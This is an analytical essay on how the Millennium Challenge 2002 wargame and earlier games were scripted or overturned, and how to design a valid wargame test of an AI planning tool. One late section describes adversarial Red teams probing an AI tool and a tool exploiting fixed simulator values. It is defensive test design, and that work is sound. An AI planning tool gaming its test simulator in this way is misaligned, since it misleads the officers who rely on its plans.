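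According to Van Riper, the controllers arrived at White's figure of four by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. If so, the figure is not evidence of how much damage Red's missiles did, and it would be a mistake to average it with the expert's count or treat it as a cautious lower estimate.

### Kernan's explanation

Kernan answered his critics at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed two faults in the simulation.

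The first concerned the ships' position. The real ships for the landing, off California, had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic, and the simulation moved the virtual ships to match them. The Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon, but now its ships were "sitting off the shore where you're looking at them". Kernan said nobody on his side had noticed until it happened, and "that's about the time he attacked".

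The second fault was in the model of the ships' self-defence systems, which came from a program built for war on the open sea. In a gulf full of civilian traffic, the simulated ships began to fire at airliners and merchant vessels, so the organisers had to "shut that piece of it off".

If both faults were as bad as Kernan says, the sinking of the fleet was largely an artefact of the model. It is hard to tell how bad they were because the accounts conflict. Red is said to have overwhelmed Blue's Aegis system, but it could not have done so if the system was switched off, as is also claimed. The memo also describes a narrower fault, in which one type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. That implies Blue could still shoot at missiles launched from ships and from land. Kernan was also less certain than later retellings suggest. When a reporter asked whether cruise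 missiles had caused most of the losses, he said that he had not yet been able to assess what happened, and that the missing defences made it "a possibility".

Van Riper's memo includes a correction for the fault it describes. The naval expert reviewed the hits and removed every one by an air-launched missile, as if Blue had shot all of those missiles down. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The correction is generous to Blue on air-launched missiles, but it keeps every hit by a surface-launched missile and does not account for the ships' distance from the shore. If the organisers really had switched off all the self-defence systems, the true correction would be larger, perhaps much larger.

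Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post about the exercise, mostly takes Kernan's side, but its author admits that the 752-page official report never gives these faults as the cause of the loss. He also repeats a claim by the naval analyst Stuart Slade that Van Riper cheated by creating forces from nowhere. Blue's own intelligence summary of 15 July casts doubt on that claim, because it had already noted Red's aircraft practising over water.

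Even a flawless simulation could not have shown how vulnerable the real fleet was. Gallup and colleagues point out that when a simulated missile meets a simulated ship, the result depends on numbers that programmers entered beforehand, so the exercise can't be used to discover those numbers. They add that the simulation's operators could lose a ship through poor handling. A simulation can still show how well the people responding to it understand the situation and what they decide.

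Red's success holds up much better on that point. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment and could see both sides, took over from Kernan at the briefing and said that he and his colleagues could see the strike coming, while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". They had wondered at the time why the staff was missing it. Cash had no motive to make this up. Misplaced ships and missing defences can't explain why the staff missed the strike, either. If anything, a fleet just off a hostile coast with a deadline about to expire should have been more alert than usual. Cash said that there had been modelling anomalies, and then asked why the staff had not anticipated any of this.

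### How low-tech was Red?

Low-tech weapons did not do most of the damage. At the briefing, a reporter relayed Van Riper's view that cruise missiles had caused most of the losses. In his memo, Van Riper lists small boats, the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters among Red's unconventional means, and writes that they "had minimal effects". He was judging the exercise as a whole and may understate their effect in the first ten minutes, but his assessment conflicts with the popular story that credits the speedboats.

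The game would in any case have hidden one of the main benefits of cheap boats. Gallup and colleagues found that it took very little account of supplies or the cost of each shot. Blue destroyed motor whaleboats with Harpoon anti-ship missiles, which no navy could afford to do for long, but the simulation did not count the expense against Blue.

Red used simple methods to command its forces. Its leaders sent their most sensitive messages by courier and kept radio for urgent tactical messages and routine administration. They discouraged the use of mobile and satellite phones. Control towers signalled to taxiing aircraft with flashing lights. Under an approach Van Riper called "in command and out of control", commanders who had known each other for years received general instructions and worked out the details themselves, so they needed fewer messages.

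There is some doubt about whether the exercise imposed realistic delays on Red when it used these methods. In the comments under the blog post, Naval Gazing's author writes that some sources have the couriers travelling at the speed of radio, and that he knows no good way to find out. If so, Red had the secrecy of a courier without the delay. That would have helped it most in fast fighting, and less in the opening strike, which it had days to prepare.

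### Denials and claims of success

Van Riper's complaints soon reached the *Army Times*, and senior officers rejected them. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, wanted to "disabuse anybody of any notion that somehow the books were cooked". General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he "absolutely" believed the exercise was not rigged. Kernan said in September, "We did not preconceive anything," though he also wished he had never used the words "free play".

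The command's final report, which stayed out of public view for years, contradicts Kernan, Mayer and Pace. According to passages Zenko quotes from it, White eventually limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and this "ensured a blue team operational victory". Kernan's denial is just about consistent with this if he meant that nobody had fixed the result before the exercise began. Van Riper says the exercise was being fixed by 31 July, a week after it started, and his earlier strike on the fleet was plainly unscripted. Mayer's and Pace's statements are harder to reconcile with the report.

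Oddly, Gallup and colleagues write that the exercise had "nearly complete free-play", which they regret because nobody could reset the conditions and run the same events again. They were studying the Navy's planners, who belonged to Blue, while the scripting took the form of orders to Red, so Red may have looked quite free from inside Blue's staff.

Claims of success need the same care. The magazine Signal reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts and that planning capability might increase as much as tenfold. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded the air component, said that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences. White had arranged for some of those defences to keep their radars on and absorb the strikes, and had planned to switch those defences off if the strikes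 didn't work. The result therefore doesn't show how the aircraft would have done against Red's own plan, which was to keep its radars off.

The command did not claim success for everything. Zenko reports that officials insisted the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts, but at the September briefing Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones, and Operational Net Assessment was not one of them. Myers, who worked for the command and thought the exercise was a success overall, wrote that the technology to support Operational Net Assessment still had to be developed.

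### Operational Net Assessment

An Operational Net Assessment was meant to describe the enemy as a system of interdependent political, economic and military parts, and to predict what would happen if Blue acted on any of them. Myers writes that it would link a commander's desired effects to the enemy's weak points, and then to a range of options for reaching them. Current planning tools are meant to do much the same.

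The version in the exercise had almost no automation. "We did this through human means," Kernan said, adding that the software to support it did not exist yet. Cash described a matrix that combined information from several separate intelligence systems and set out what would happen if Blue took a given action. Two years earlier, he had pictured a "smart box" that would take a commander's problem and return courses of action. By September 2002 he had come to think that planning depended far more on education and discussion, and he regretted having promoted the assessment as a "know-all, see-all tool".

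Asked about the surprise attack, Cash said of the assessment, "Well, obviously, it failed." It did not fail for lack of data. Van Riper quotes a Blue intelligence summary from 15 July, 12 days before the strike, which judged that Red's flights over water were consistent with training to make surface-launched and air-launched missiles reach a valuable American ship at almost the same moment. Red later attacked in nearly this way.

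Bell, unlike his staff, sensed that something was coming, but he still lost his fleet. Cash put Bell's suspicion down to a new network that let commanders talk to each other almost 24 hours a day. The staffs' recommendations did not match what the commanders' experience told them. Cash warned, however, that a gut feeling was not much use to an experimenter.

Red's use of couriers is a similar case. Van Riper writes that the database described Red's whole approach to communications, and that Blue nonetheless seemed to go on relying on its ability to intercept signals. His evidence for Blue's reliance is weaker than it first appears, because he and his team had no access to Blue's information during the exercise and were judging from what Blue did. His one detailed example concerns a cell within White, rather than Blue's staff. The cell scripted intelligence for the game and used a computer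 model to work out how Blue's attacks would affect Red's communications. Its members assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain links, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They changed their minds only after detailed briefings on Red's methods.

Assuming that an enemy will behave as you would is called mirror-imaging. It was arguably worse for White to make this mistake than for Blue. If White's umpires believed that Red would use the phone, they might give Blue intercepts of calls that Red never made, and Blue's officers would be right to trust them because they had no other source of information. Van Riper does not say whether White sent Blue any such reports.

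Cash does report one success. Bell had been considering a large conventional attack when his operations chief used a matrix to show him that removing two people would achieve more at less risk. The argument from the assessment persuaded Bell, and he emphasized this in the review afterwards. Van Riper seems to be describing the same operation when he writes that Bell cited a special-forces raid on 1 August as proof that the assessment worked. But according to the memo, the information behind that raid came to Blue's staff directly from special-operations personnel in White, who only later "reverse-engineered" the plan to tie it to the database. If Van Riper is right, the assessment did not produce the best result credited to it.

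The accounts also differ over a strike on a chemical weapons store. Kernan said that a weapons specialist had chosen the wrong munition without all the available information, that the decision never reached Bell, and that the strike would have had "horrific effects" on civilians. Cash asked why the assessment had given no warning. In the memo, Bell decides to bomb the site to spare his own troops, and White then rules that the bombs worked perfectly and hurt nobody. Both versions are evidence against the assessment, which was meant to predict this kind of side effect. White's ruling would also have removed the failure from the game's results.

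The database held at least two facts that should have changed Blue's plans, but as far as anyone can tell, they didn't. More sensors would not have fixed that. The exercise can't show whether the assessment tool was to blame, mainly because no second staff faced the same attack without it. The headquarters that had prepared for the exercise also went to Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice. Cash admitted that he had made the staff use the new tools without changing the way it planned. The officers may have trusted the assessment too much, ignored it, or been too busy learning how to use it, and any staff might have missed the strike.

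The exercise is even weaker evidence about AI. A reporter asked Cash whether he was running into "an artificial intelligence wall", where a commander can see something that a codified staff cannot. "Boy, I agree with that," he said. "Now prove it." Millennium Challenge could not have proved it, because the assessment did not learn from data or rank plans by itself. A present-day language model with access to the same database could probably have found the entry on couriers in seconds, if an officer had thought to ask how Red sent its orders. It might also have drafted a plan to destroy Red's radio links and listen to its phones, because that usually works.

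## When does controlling a wargame fix its result?

Every wargame needs some control, because somebody has to decide what each side owns, whether a missile hits and when the game ends. Control becomes a problem when someone later presents as a finding something the controllers had already decided. Critics of Millennium Challenge 2002 tend to call everything White did to Red "rigged", but refloating a fleet, banning night attacks and ordering Red to switch on its radars each undermine different conclusions and leave others unaffected.

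### What a win is worth

Suppose a navy wants to know whether its planning tool is sound, meaning that plans made with it usually survive an opponent who is free to attack them. In this invented example, Blue wins 90% of free games with a sound tool and 30% with an unsound one. Blue plays one game and wins.

Suppose 200 such tools, half of them sound, are each tested in one free game. Blue wins 90 games with the sound tools and 30 with the unsound ones, so a win raises the odds that a tool is sound from even to 3 to 1. This threefold increase is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the tool is sound divided by its probability if the tool is unsound.

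P(win | sound) / P(win | unsound) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

A win triples the odds someone gave the tool beforehand. A sceptic who gave it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9, which is 25%. A loss is stronger evidence here, because its ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, which divides the odds by seven.

If White guarantees the win, Blue wins all 200 games. The ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and half the winners are sound, as before, so the win is no evidence about the tool.

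Most control is less complete than that. If White rescues Blue in half the games Blue would otherwise lose, Blue wins 95% with a sound tool and 65% with an unsound one, and the ratio for a win drops to about 1.5. The ratio for a loss doesn't change: 5% against 35% is still one seventh. Help from White therefore makes Blue's wins much weaker evidence about the tool without weakening the evidence from its losses, provided White is equally ready to rescue Blue with either tool. In 2002, for instance, Blue's unscripted failure to find Red's general is better evidence than its scripted success.

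Nobody knows the real percentages for a military planning tool, but it is still useful to ask whether a bad tool would have been more likely than a good one to lose this particular game.

### Limits set beforehand

White might forbid couriers in the strait game because the game has no rule for how fast they travel. If Blue then wins, the result still holds against a Red that uses its radios. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a catalogue of the ways military games fail, accepts limits that a game's objectives require and treats other artificial limits on the players' options as a fault.

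However, a limit can fix a result as firmly as a script. Suppose the unsound tool's only defect is that it can't tell decoys from launchers. If White bans decoys, Blue wins 90% of games with either tool and the ratio is 1 again, even though both sides play freely throughout. Readers told that play was free wouldn't suspect a problem unless the report also listed the ban.

The limits may also concern people outside the two teams. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) describes a game at the US Naval War College in 2000 in which Blue had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the controllers playing the national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions that let Blue strike first and win a "smashing victory". The verdict was that computer networks had made command faster and that this was a very good thing. Rubel, who chaired the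 college's wargaming department, thinks the imaginary leadership was too unrealistic to support that verdict. The game may still have shown how fast Blue's commanders could act once they had permission, but not whether a real president would have given it in time.

### Resets

*How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) reproduces General Pace's 2002 defence of the reset, which is hard to fault within its limits. He said that if he were killed on the first day he would sit idle for the next 13, but if he were brought back to life the organisers would get "13 more days' worth of experiment" out of him. With thousands of troops waiting for a landing, stopping the game would have been strange. After a reset, Blue can still find out whether it could land an army if its fleet survived.

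But a reset is valid only if the organisers keep the first result and report it with the second. Suppose Blue loses a free game, White resets it, and Blue wins the next one. Someone who hears only about the win will triple the odds that the tool is sound. If the games are independent, someone who hears about both should instead multiply the odds by (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.43, which cuts them by more than half.

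Gary Anderson, who was on the Red team in 2002, and Dave Dilegge write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that White promised Red that it would note the earlier runs in the analysis, but that this "did not happen". That may be a little too harsh, since according to Zenko the command's final report describes how Red caught Blue off guard, though it came out long after officials had claimed success.

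Anderson and Dilegge also recall that White restored the fleet several times, taking capabilities away from Red each time, until Blue could compete. (Zenko describes only one refloating.) If Anderson and Dilegge are right, Blue was bound to succeed eventually, and its later successes are almost useless as evidence. Zenko writes that General Bell's Blue team also applied the lessons of its defeat and fended off Red's later attacks. Such learning is a benefit of continuing the game, but because Red had also been weakened, nobody can tell how much of Blue's improvement came from it.

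### Orders to Red

Pace gave a more general defence at a Pentagon briefing on 20 August 2002, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002). He said that an experiment changes one condition at a time, while in a free-play exercise one mind works against another. Millennium Challenge ran both at once. White asked Red not to take actions that would have made the experiment's data useless. Some participants were bound to feel controlled, Pace added, because "somebody has to be the object of the other person's experiment."

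If a game is meant to measure how long a staff needs to plan a landing, Red must not cancel the landing. Rubel thinks that in games about command, observers can treat the officers' messages and orders as real data, even though the missiles are simulated. A strait game in which White orders Red to defend a particular island could still show whether Blue's officers check the tool's sources, or how long they take to agree on a plan.

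A game in which White restrains Red can't show who would have won. Pace's argument gives White a reason to restrain Red, but it doesn't justify counting Blue's success against a restrained Red as a victory. White's orders can also make even the moves Red chooses freely poor evidence. Rubel warns that Red players who are blocked from reasonable moves may "mentally disengage" and then make decisions that a committed opponent would not.

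### Overturned rulings and Unified Vision 2001

Sometimes an umpire should overturn a result. In a class at the Naval War College, students played a board game in which a small Red force scored a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. Red did this five times in a row, which has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening, and badly damaged a larger fleet. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" the Blue player protested. Rubel largely agrees, because most wargames are played only once, so an unlikely roll can distort every decision that follows.

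Umpires may dismiss a dice roll as freakish mainly when it hurts the side they favour. They can guard against this by agreeing in advance how unlikely a result must be before they reject it, and by applying the rule to both sides.

In many military games, umpires judge what happened without using dice. Rubel describes how they may start from the situation the next phase requires and work backwards to the battles that would have produced it. He thinks such games can still expose defects in a plan. They can't show which side would win, because the umpires have chosen the outcome to suit the timetable.

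Unified Vision 2001, which Joint Forces Command ran the year before Millennium Challenge, went further. Van Riper played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles deep underground. Zenko writes that at a crucial point White told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. White assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas about effects-based operations, in which planners choose attacks for their wider effects on the enemy. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next year's game would be free and honest.

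An assumption like this is acceptable if the game is about something else. For example, White could grant Blue perfect sensors and ask what the enemy's government would do after losing its missiles, and the answer would hold for a world with perfect sensors. But White would have destroyed the missiles whatever Blue planned, so their loss is no evidence that the planning worked.

### The Japanese games before Midway

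The most famous overturned ruling dates from May 1942, when the Japanese navy gamed its planned attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In the usual story, several Japanese carriers sank in the game, the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and the Americans sank the carriers for real in June. An October 2002 U.S. Naval Institute article on Millennium Challenge told this story as a warning about rigged games.

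The details are less damning. Rob Doane, the curator of the Naval War College Museum, describes them in the museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice roll gave them nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who ran the game, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* reappeared in a later game. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and all of them missed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. So Ugaki was probably right about the bombers, and the game "predicted" the loss of the two ships only by giving the wrong aircraft an improbable success. Rubel also defends the ruling.

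The incident may not even have taken place. No records of the game survive, and the story comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor. Fuchida is a poor witness. He claimed that the Japanese carriers at Midway were minutes from launching a decisive strike when the dive bombers arrived. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) recounts how the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used the carriers' flight records to show that the strike aircraft were still below deck. A Japanese correspondent told them that the book contained "transparent lies".

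Doane calls Fuchida the only eyewitness to have described the game, but Fuchida wrote his book with Masatake Okumiya, who was also there. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on the blog Naval Wargames, quotes a passage from the book that names Okumiya as the umpire who threw the dice. The two men are hardly independent witnesses, and the blogger suspects they wanted to shift blame for the defeat onto Ugaki.

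Fuchida and Okumiya write that Ugaki frequently set rulings aside, and that the verdicts on air combat changed "always in favor of the Japanese forces". If they were truthful, this pattern matters more than the nine hits. Correcting one ruling can be good umpiring, but a long run of corrections in the same direction means that the plan could hardly have failed in the game, so its success there was no reason to trust it.

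The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* repeats another version, which would be even worse if true. The officer playing the Americans did almost exactly what the Americans later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". *Naval Wargames* traces this story to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who tells it second-hand without naming a source. Fuchida and Okumiya never mention it, though it would have strongly supported their case.

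The stronger criticism of the Japanese staff is that it ignored a question raised during the games about what would happen if American carriers ambushed Japan's while they were attacking Midway. Rubel believes the staff ignored it because the whole plan depended on surprise, and that it should at least have sent out more search planes. According to the blog's summary of the historian Gordon Prange, it was Ugaki who worried about an ambush, and a staff officer of the carrier force brushed him off. Some response did follow, since the carrier force was ordered to keep half its torpedo bombers armed against ships.

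The staff played again on 25 May, the day before the carriers were due to sail. This time the American carriers came out to fight, and both were lost, while one Japanese carrier sank and two were damaged. Nobody seems to have overturned that result, which was bad enough to upset the plans for the rest of 1942, but the fleet sailed anyway. Even when controllers leave a result alone, they can waste it by holding the game too late for anyone to change the plan.

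### Selective reporting

The people who report on a wargame can fix its apparent result after it ends. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge*, Van Riper quotes the command's analysis plan for 2002, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept under test and did not include rejection. A concept that failed completely would presumably need revision, so the exercise would still count as a success.

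Weuve and colleagues list failures of analysis that include "declaring victory", throwing out inconvenient conclusions, and failing to record the controllers' interventions. Failing to record interventions does the most lasting harm. If the record includes each order and each changed ruling, with the reason, an outsider can discard the scripted parts and use the rest, regardless of the official summary. Van Riper, who commanded Red in the 2002 game, recorded much of this in a memo, but only because he was angry enough to write it.

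### Who wants which result?

Few of these distortions require dishonesty. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, a researcher at the Naval War College, looks at the people with power over a game's director: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who commissioned the game. He borrows three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to repeat an experiment exactly. He argues that all three may apply to these people in any important wargame.

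His own examples involve interference more than fraud. He watched a retired three-star officer, who led a team of players, redesign a game during play. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative forced through changes over the director's objections, and afterwards nobody could compare the play before the changes with the play after them. He advises directors to warn of the likely harm and, if their superiors order the change anyway, to make it and state in the report who wanted it and what effect it had.

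Controllers also have to keep to a schedule. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel points out that a defence game lasts a fixed number of days, unlike a chess game, which lasts until somebody wins. When play falls behind, the director skips ahead and assumes decisions that the players never made. According to Anderson and Dilegge, the conflict of interest was more direct in 2002, because the staff who had developed the concepts oversaw the Red, Blue and White cells and also ran the analysis.

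Players want to avoid looking foolish, and many object to the scenario early on so that they have an excuse if they lose, but their complaints can also expose real errors. Rubel recalls a student game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff examined the software and found that it gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before night-vision goggles. If the error had favoured Blue, it might never have been found, because winning players seldom question the software.

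Zenko writes that Van Riper, playing Red, distrusted the new concepts and set out to win outright to expose their flaws. A test needs an opponent with that attitude, but a determined player will also exploit the game itself. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who kept his radars off in a computer game to hide his ship. He had noticed that the computer switched from two-minute to 30-second turns whenever missiles were on their way, so he waited for the shorter turns, then turned on his radars and shot the missiles down. If Red wins at the strait by a trick like this, its victory is a model artefact, so White should stop the trick and let Red keep trying to win.

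Rubel's essay proposes a "wargaming inspector general" to observe the big games and report on them. The nearest thing so far is *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The review covered how the Pentagon runs its games rather than whether particular results were sound. GAO found that the Pentagon had never assessed the risks of relying on outside companies and research centres for wargames, that it kept wargame data in systems that didn't share with one another, and that none of the services had standard qualifications for the people involved.

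The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists three as implemented, all on training and qualifications in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The other seven were still open at GAO's latest update, and GAO had received no news of progress on any of them as of December 2025. These seven include the assessment of outside providers, a common approach to sharing data, and the Army's and Marine Corps' reviews of qualifications, which are supposed to cover Red players. Until wargame data are easier to get, an officer who reads that a planning tool won its wargame will have trouble finding out whether it lost an earlier one.

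## How should a wargame test an AI planning tool?

A game can have free play and an honest record and still not be a good test of a planning tool. Suppose the staff at the strait uses its tool, Red plays as it likes, and Blue gets ten of its twelve merchant ships through. The staff might have done just as well with paper maps, or it might have planned badly and been lucky with the dice. It might also have planned well, but against a Red that had never seen the tool, when a real enemy would have had months to study it.

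Each of these doubts concerns validity, the degree to which a test supports the conclusion that people draw from it. A game has internal validity if the tool caused the result, rather than some other difference between the games. It has construct validity if the score measures what it is meant to, which here is the quality of the planning. It has external validity if the result would also hold in war.

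Internal validity is easy to lose. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008) gives the example of a unit that looks for targets with its old sensors on the first day of an exercise and with new ones on the second. If it finds more on the second day, the new sensors may be better, or the operators may have had a day's practice. Kass, an analyst at the US Army's test command, adds that the players must first be able to use the new equipment. He calls it almost a truism that most experiments mainly teach their organisers that the equipment wasn't ready.

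Improving one kind of validity tends to damage another. Organisers can isolate the tool's effect by holding everything else constant, but the game then looks less like war. If they allow free play, the games differ too much for anyone to tell what the tool contributed, which is why Kass rates wargames as weak at isolating causes. He thinks no single experiment can be fully valid and recommends a series of different ones.

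### Can a wargame be an experiment?

Several leading wargamers think a wargame mostly can't test an AI planning tool. Rubel holds that games produce "indicative" knowledge, meaning that they can point to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect but can't prove them. He uses John Hanley's scale, which sorts problems by what people don't know. The scale starts with engineering problems, where nothing important is unknown, then moves to problems of chance with known odds, such as where a submarine is likely to be, and then to problems in which opponents make independent choices. It ends with problems that people understand too poorly even to list what matters, and Rubel puts war there. If he is right, a model of war will omit things its designers don't know about, and replaying the game won't add them.

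Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, thinks a game's value lies largely in its effect on the players. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that a game gives people a "synthetic experience" closer to real life than a book or a film, because they have to act and live with the consequences. The classic example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s. Admiral Nimitz later said that nothing in the war with Japan had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. That exception is awkward, since a game that tests an AI planning tool against a low-tech opponent would need to reveal exactly this kind of unconventional method.

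Players can also learn something false from a wargame. Perla and McGrady criticise Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack, for assuming that each patient would infect ten others, far too many in their view. After the game, the former senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president, told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". An officer who has watched a planning tool win a gripping game may be just as convinced by the game, whatever the quality of its data.

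Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, defend the traditional view from Rubel's old department at the Naval War College. They compare demanding quantitative rigour of a wargame to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who wants a number for an answer should use another method.

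A navy deciding whether to buy a planning tool wants to know whether staffs plan better with it than without it, and roughly how much better. In *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) proposed combining digital games with experimental methods, so that researchers could collect large sets of human decisions and others could repeat the work. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) make the same argument against traditional games, most of which organisers play only once. One of their examples is whether decision-support algorithms make nuclear escalation more likely. To find out, researchers should run games with and without the algorithms, assign players to the two versions at random and keep everything else the same.

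Researchers have used wargames to test the effect of individual weapons. In SIGNAL, a game they built with colleagues from the US national laboratories, they add or remove a weapon by changing the cards that players hold. The results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) calls for similar games in which only the presence of AI decision support varies, with dozens or even hundreds of plays.

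In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) support both experimental and traditional games. They think the main advantage of games is ecological validity, meaning that players behave much as they would in real life. In *Article Review 157*, a review of their work, Tecott (2022) replies that games may well be more realistic than surveys but still not realistic enough, because no player faces the stress of a decision that could kill millions. She also finds it odd that they warn against using games to predict while explaining how to test theories with them, since a theory that passed repeated tests should improve predictions.

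Standardised play removes invention, which is the most important objection to it when the opponent is low-tech. One game about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems has run more than 100 times, but it has no opposing player. Each group responds once to a written crisis, mainly by marking actions on a form, and then does the same for a more severe version. Goldblum and Reddie admit that the requirements of their own experiment "limited some creativity". Rautenbach answers, correctly, that chess has strict rules and still leaves room for deep creativity. But a chess player can't add a new piece, and the Marine who hid behind a fir tree did something very much like that.

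Organisers can get around much of this by standardising the starting position, time, information and budgets while leaving the moves free. The games will still vary a lot, so detecting a small benefit from the tool would take many games. Kass advises putting realism first when the expected effect is large and the main question is whether it occurs under operational conditions. The effect is large if decoys lead a tool to recommend a disastrous plan. Rubel, who counts the officers' orders in a game as real data, also accepts that researchers have obtained valid statistics on command by running simple games many times. The same method could be used to study how a staff uses a planning tool.

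### Hazards in testing an AI tool

Some distortions affect all games about equally. Rubel notes that players are bolder than real commanders because nobody dies and they don't have to save ships for later battles. This makes games less realistic, but staffs with and without an AI tool are probably bold to a similar degree, so a comparison between them may still be valid. Other distortions arise from testing AI and mainly affect the staff with the tool.

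Clean data is the easiest of these to introduce by accident. White has to write the sensor reports, and because software tends to reject badly formatted files, the organisers tidy the reports until every contact has a position, a time and a label. This removes the late, missing and contradictory reports that might have made the tool fail. The tool then looks better than it is, while officers with a map and a telephone gain much less from the tidying.

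A simulator can also rule out the tactic that would have beaten the tool. Compton and colleagues point out that some simulations need programmed behaviour for virtually every encounter between enemy and American forces. If the program has no couriers, Red can't send one, even if the rules allow it. Umpires therefore need the authority to rule on moves that the software can't represent. They can still use models to calculate the odds of common engagements beforehand, or to work out which sensors can detect what, a question Compton and colleagues consider largely a matter of physics.

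The problem is worse if the developers built the tool in the same simulator. Suppose every simulated missile battery takes exactly 20 minutes to move. A tool trained on thousands of simulated battles may learn to time its strikes for the nineteenth minute, and its plans will work in the simulator but fail against a battery with a faster crew. White can check for this by changing such numbers within plausible limits, without giving the tool the new values, and seeing whether its plans still work. Testing in another company's simulator would be a stronger check, provided it doesn't share the same assumptions.

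Red also needs to know something about the tool, or it can only fight the staff. Red can infer some of this without access to the tool. In Walsh and colleagues' drone game, the Red team worked out from incomplete knowledge what functions the system must perform. All of those functions existed in the real design, and 20 of the 21 attacks were relevant to it. But the Go attackers needed long practice against the actual program, so Red should have a copy of the planning tool for at least a few days. White should also count Red's attempts, since a trick that Red found on its third try is more worrying than one that took 3,000 tries.

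The vendor of an AI planning tool knows its weaknesses best. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of professional wargamers, recommends that a game's sponsor and key stakeholders play Red, and never play Blue or serve as umpires. By that logic, the vendor's engineers should play Red. They may be reluctant to make their own product fail, so they should work alongside officers who are eager to do so.

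Players learn between rounds, as Kass's sensor operators did, and the software may change too. Some tools keep notes from earlier sessions, and a supplier may install an update partway through a test. The White cell should freeze the software version and erase the tool's memory before each game.

### A design for the strait

Suppose the navy wants to test whether the tool helps a staff get the convoy through against an opponent who may use any cheap method. White runs three kinds of game, called arms. In the first, the staff plans with its usual maps and reports. In the second, it also has the tool. In the third, it has the tool, but White degrades the data: some reports arrive six hours late, a quarter of the satellite images are missing and some ships appear twice. White sets these rates before play, preferably from records of real exercises. Red's decoys and silences affect Blue's reports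 in all three arms, so the data are imperfect even where White doesn't degrade them.

Three staffs of eight officers and three Red cells of four people play three rounds of three simultaneous games. White assigns the officers to staffs at random, and every staff must pass a test to finish its training on the tool.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff A | Alone, against Red 1 | Tool, against Red 2 | Tool with degraded data, against Red 3 |
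| Staff B | Tool, against Red 3 | Tool with degraded data, against Red 1 | Alone, against Red 2 |
| Staff C | Tool with degraded data, against Red 2 | Alone, against Red 3 | Tool, against Red 1 |

Every staff plays once in each arm and meets each Red cell once. Every Red cell faces each arm once, so an unusually clever cell doesn't skew the result for just one arm. Each round uses a new coastline and new forces, which stops players from reusing their plans. If everybody has improved by the third round, all the arms benefit about equally. Kass calls this counterbalancing. It isn't perfect here, because a staff that plans alone in round 2 or 3 has always just played a game with degraded data and may be warier than usual. A second set of nine games, with new staffs and the order reversed, would correct for that.

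The larger gap in the design is that no staff works on degraded data without the tool. If staffs do badly with the tool on that data, they might have done just as badly without it. Only adding this as a fourth arm would settle the question.

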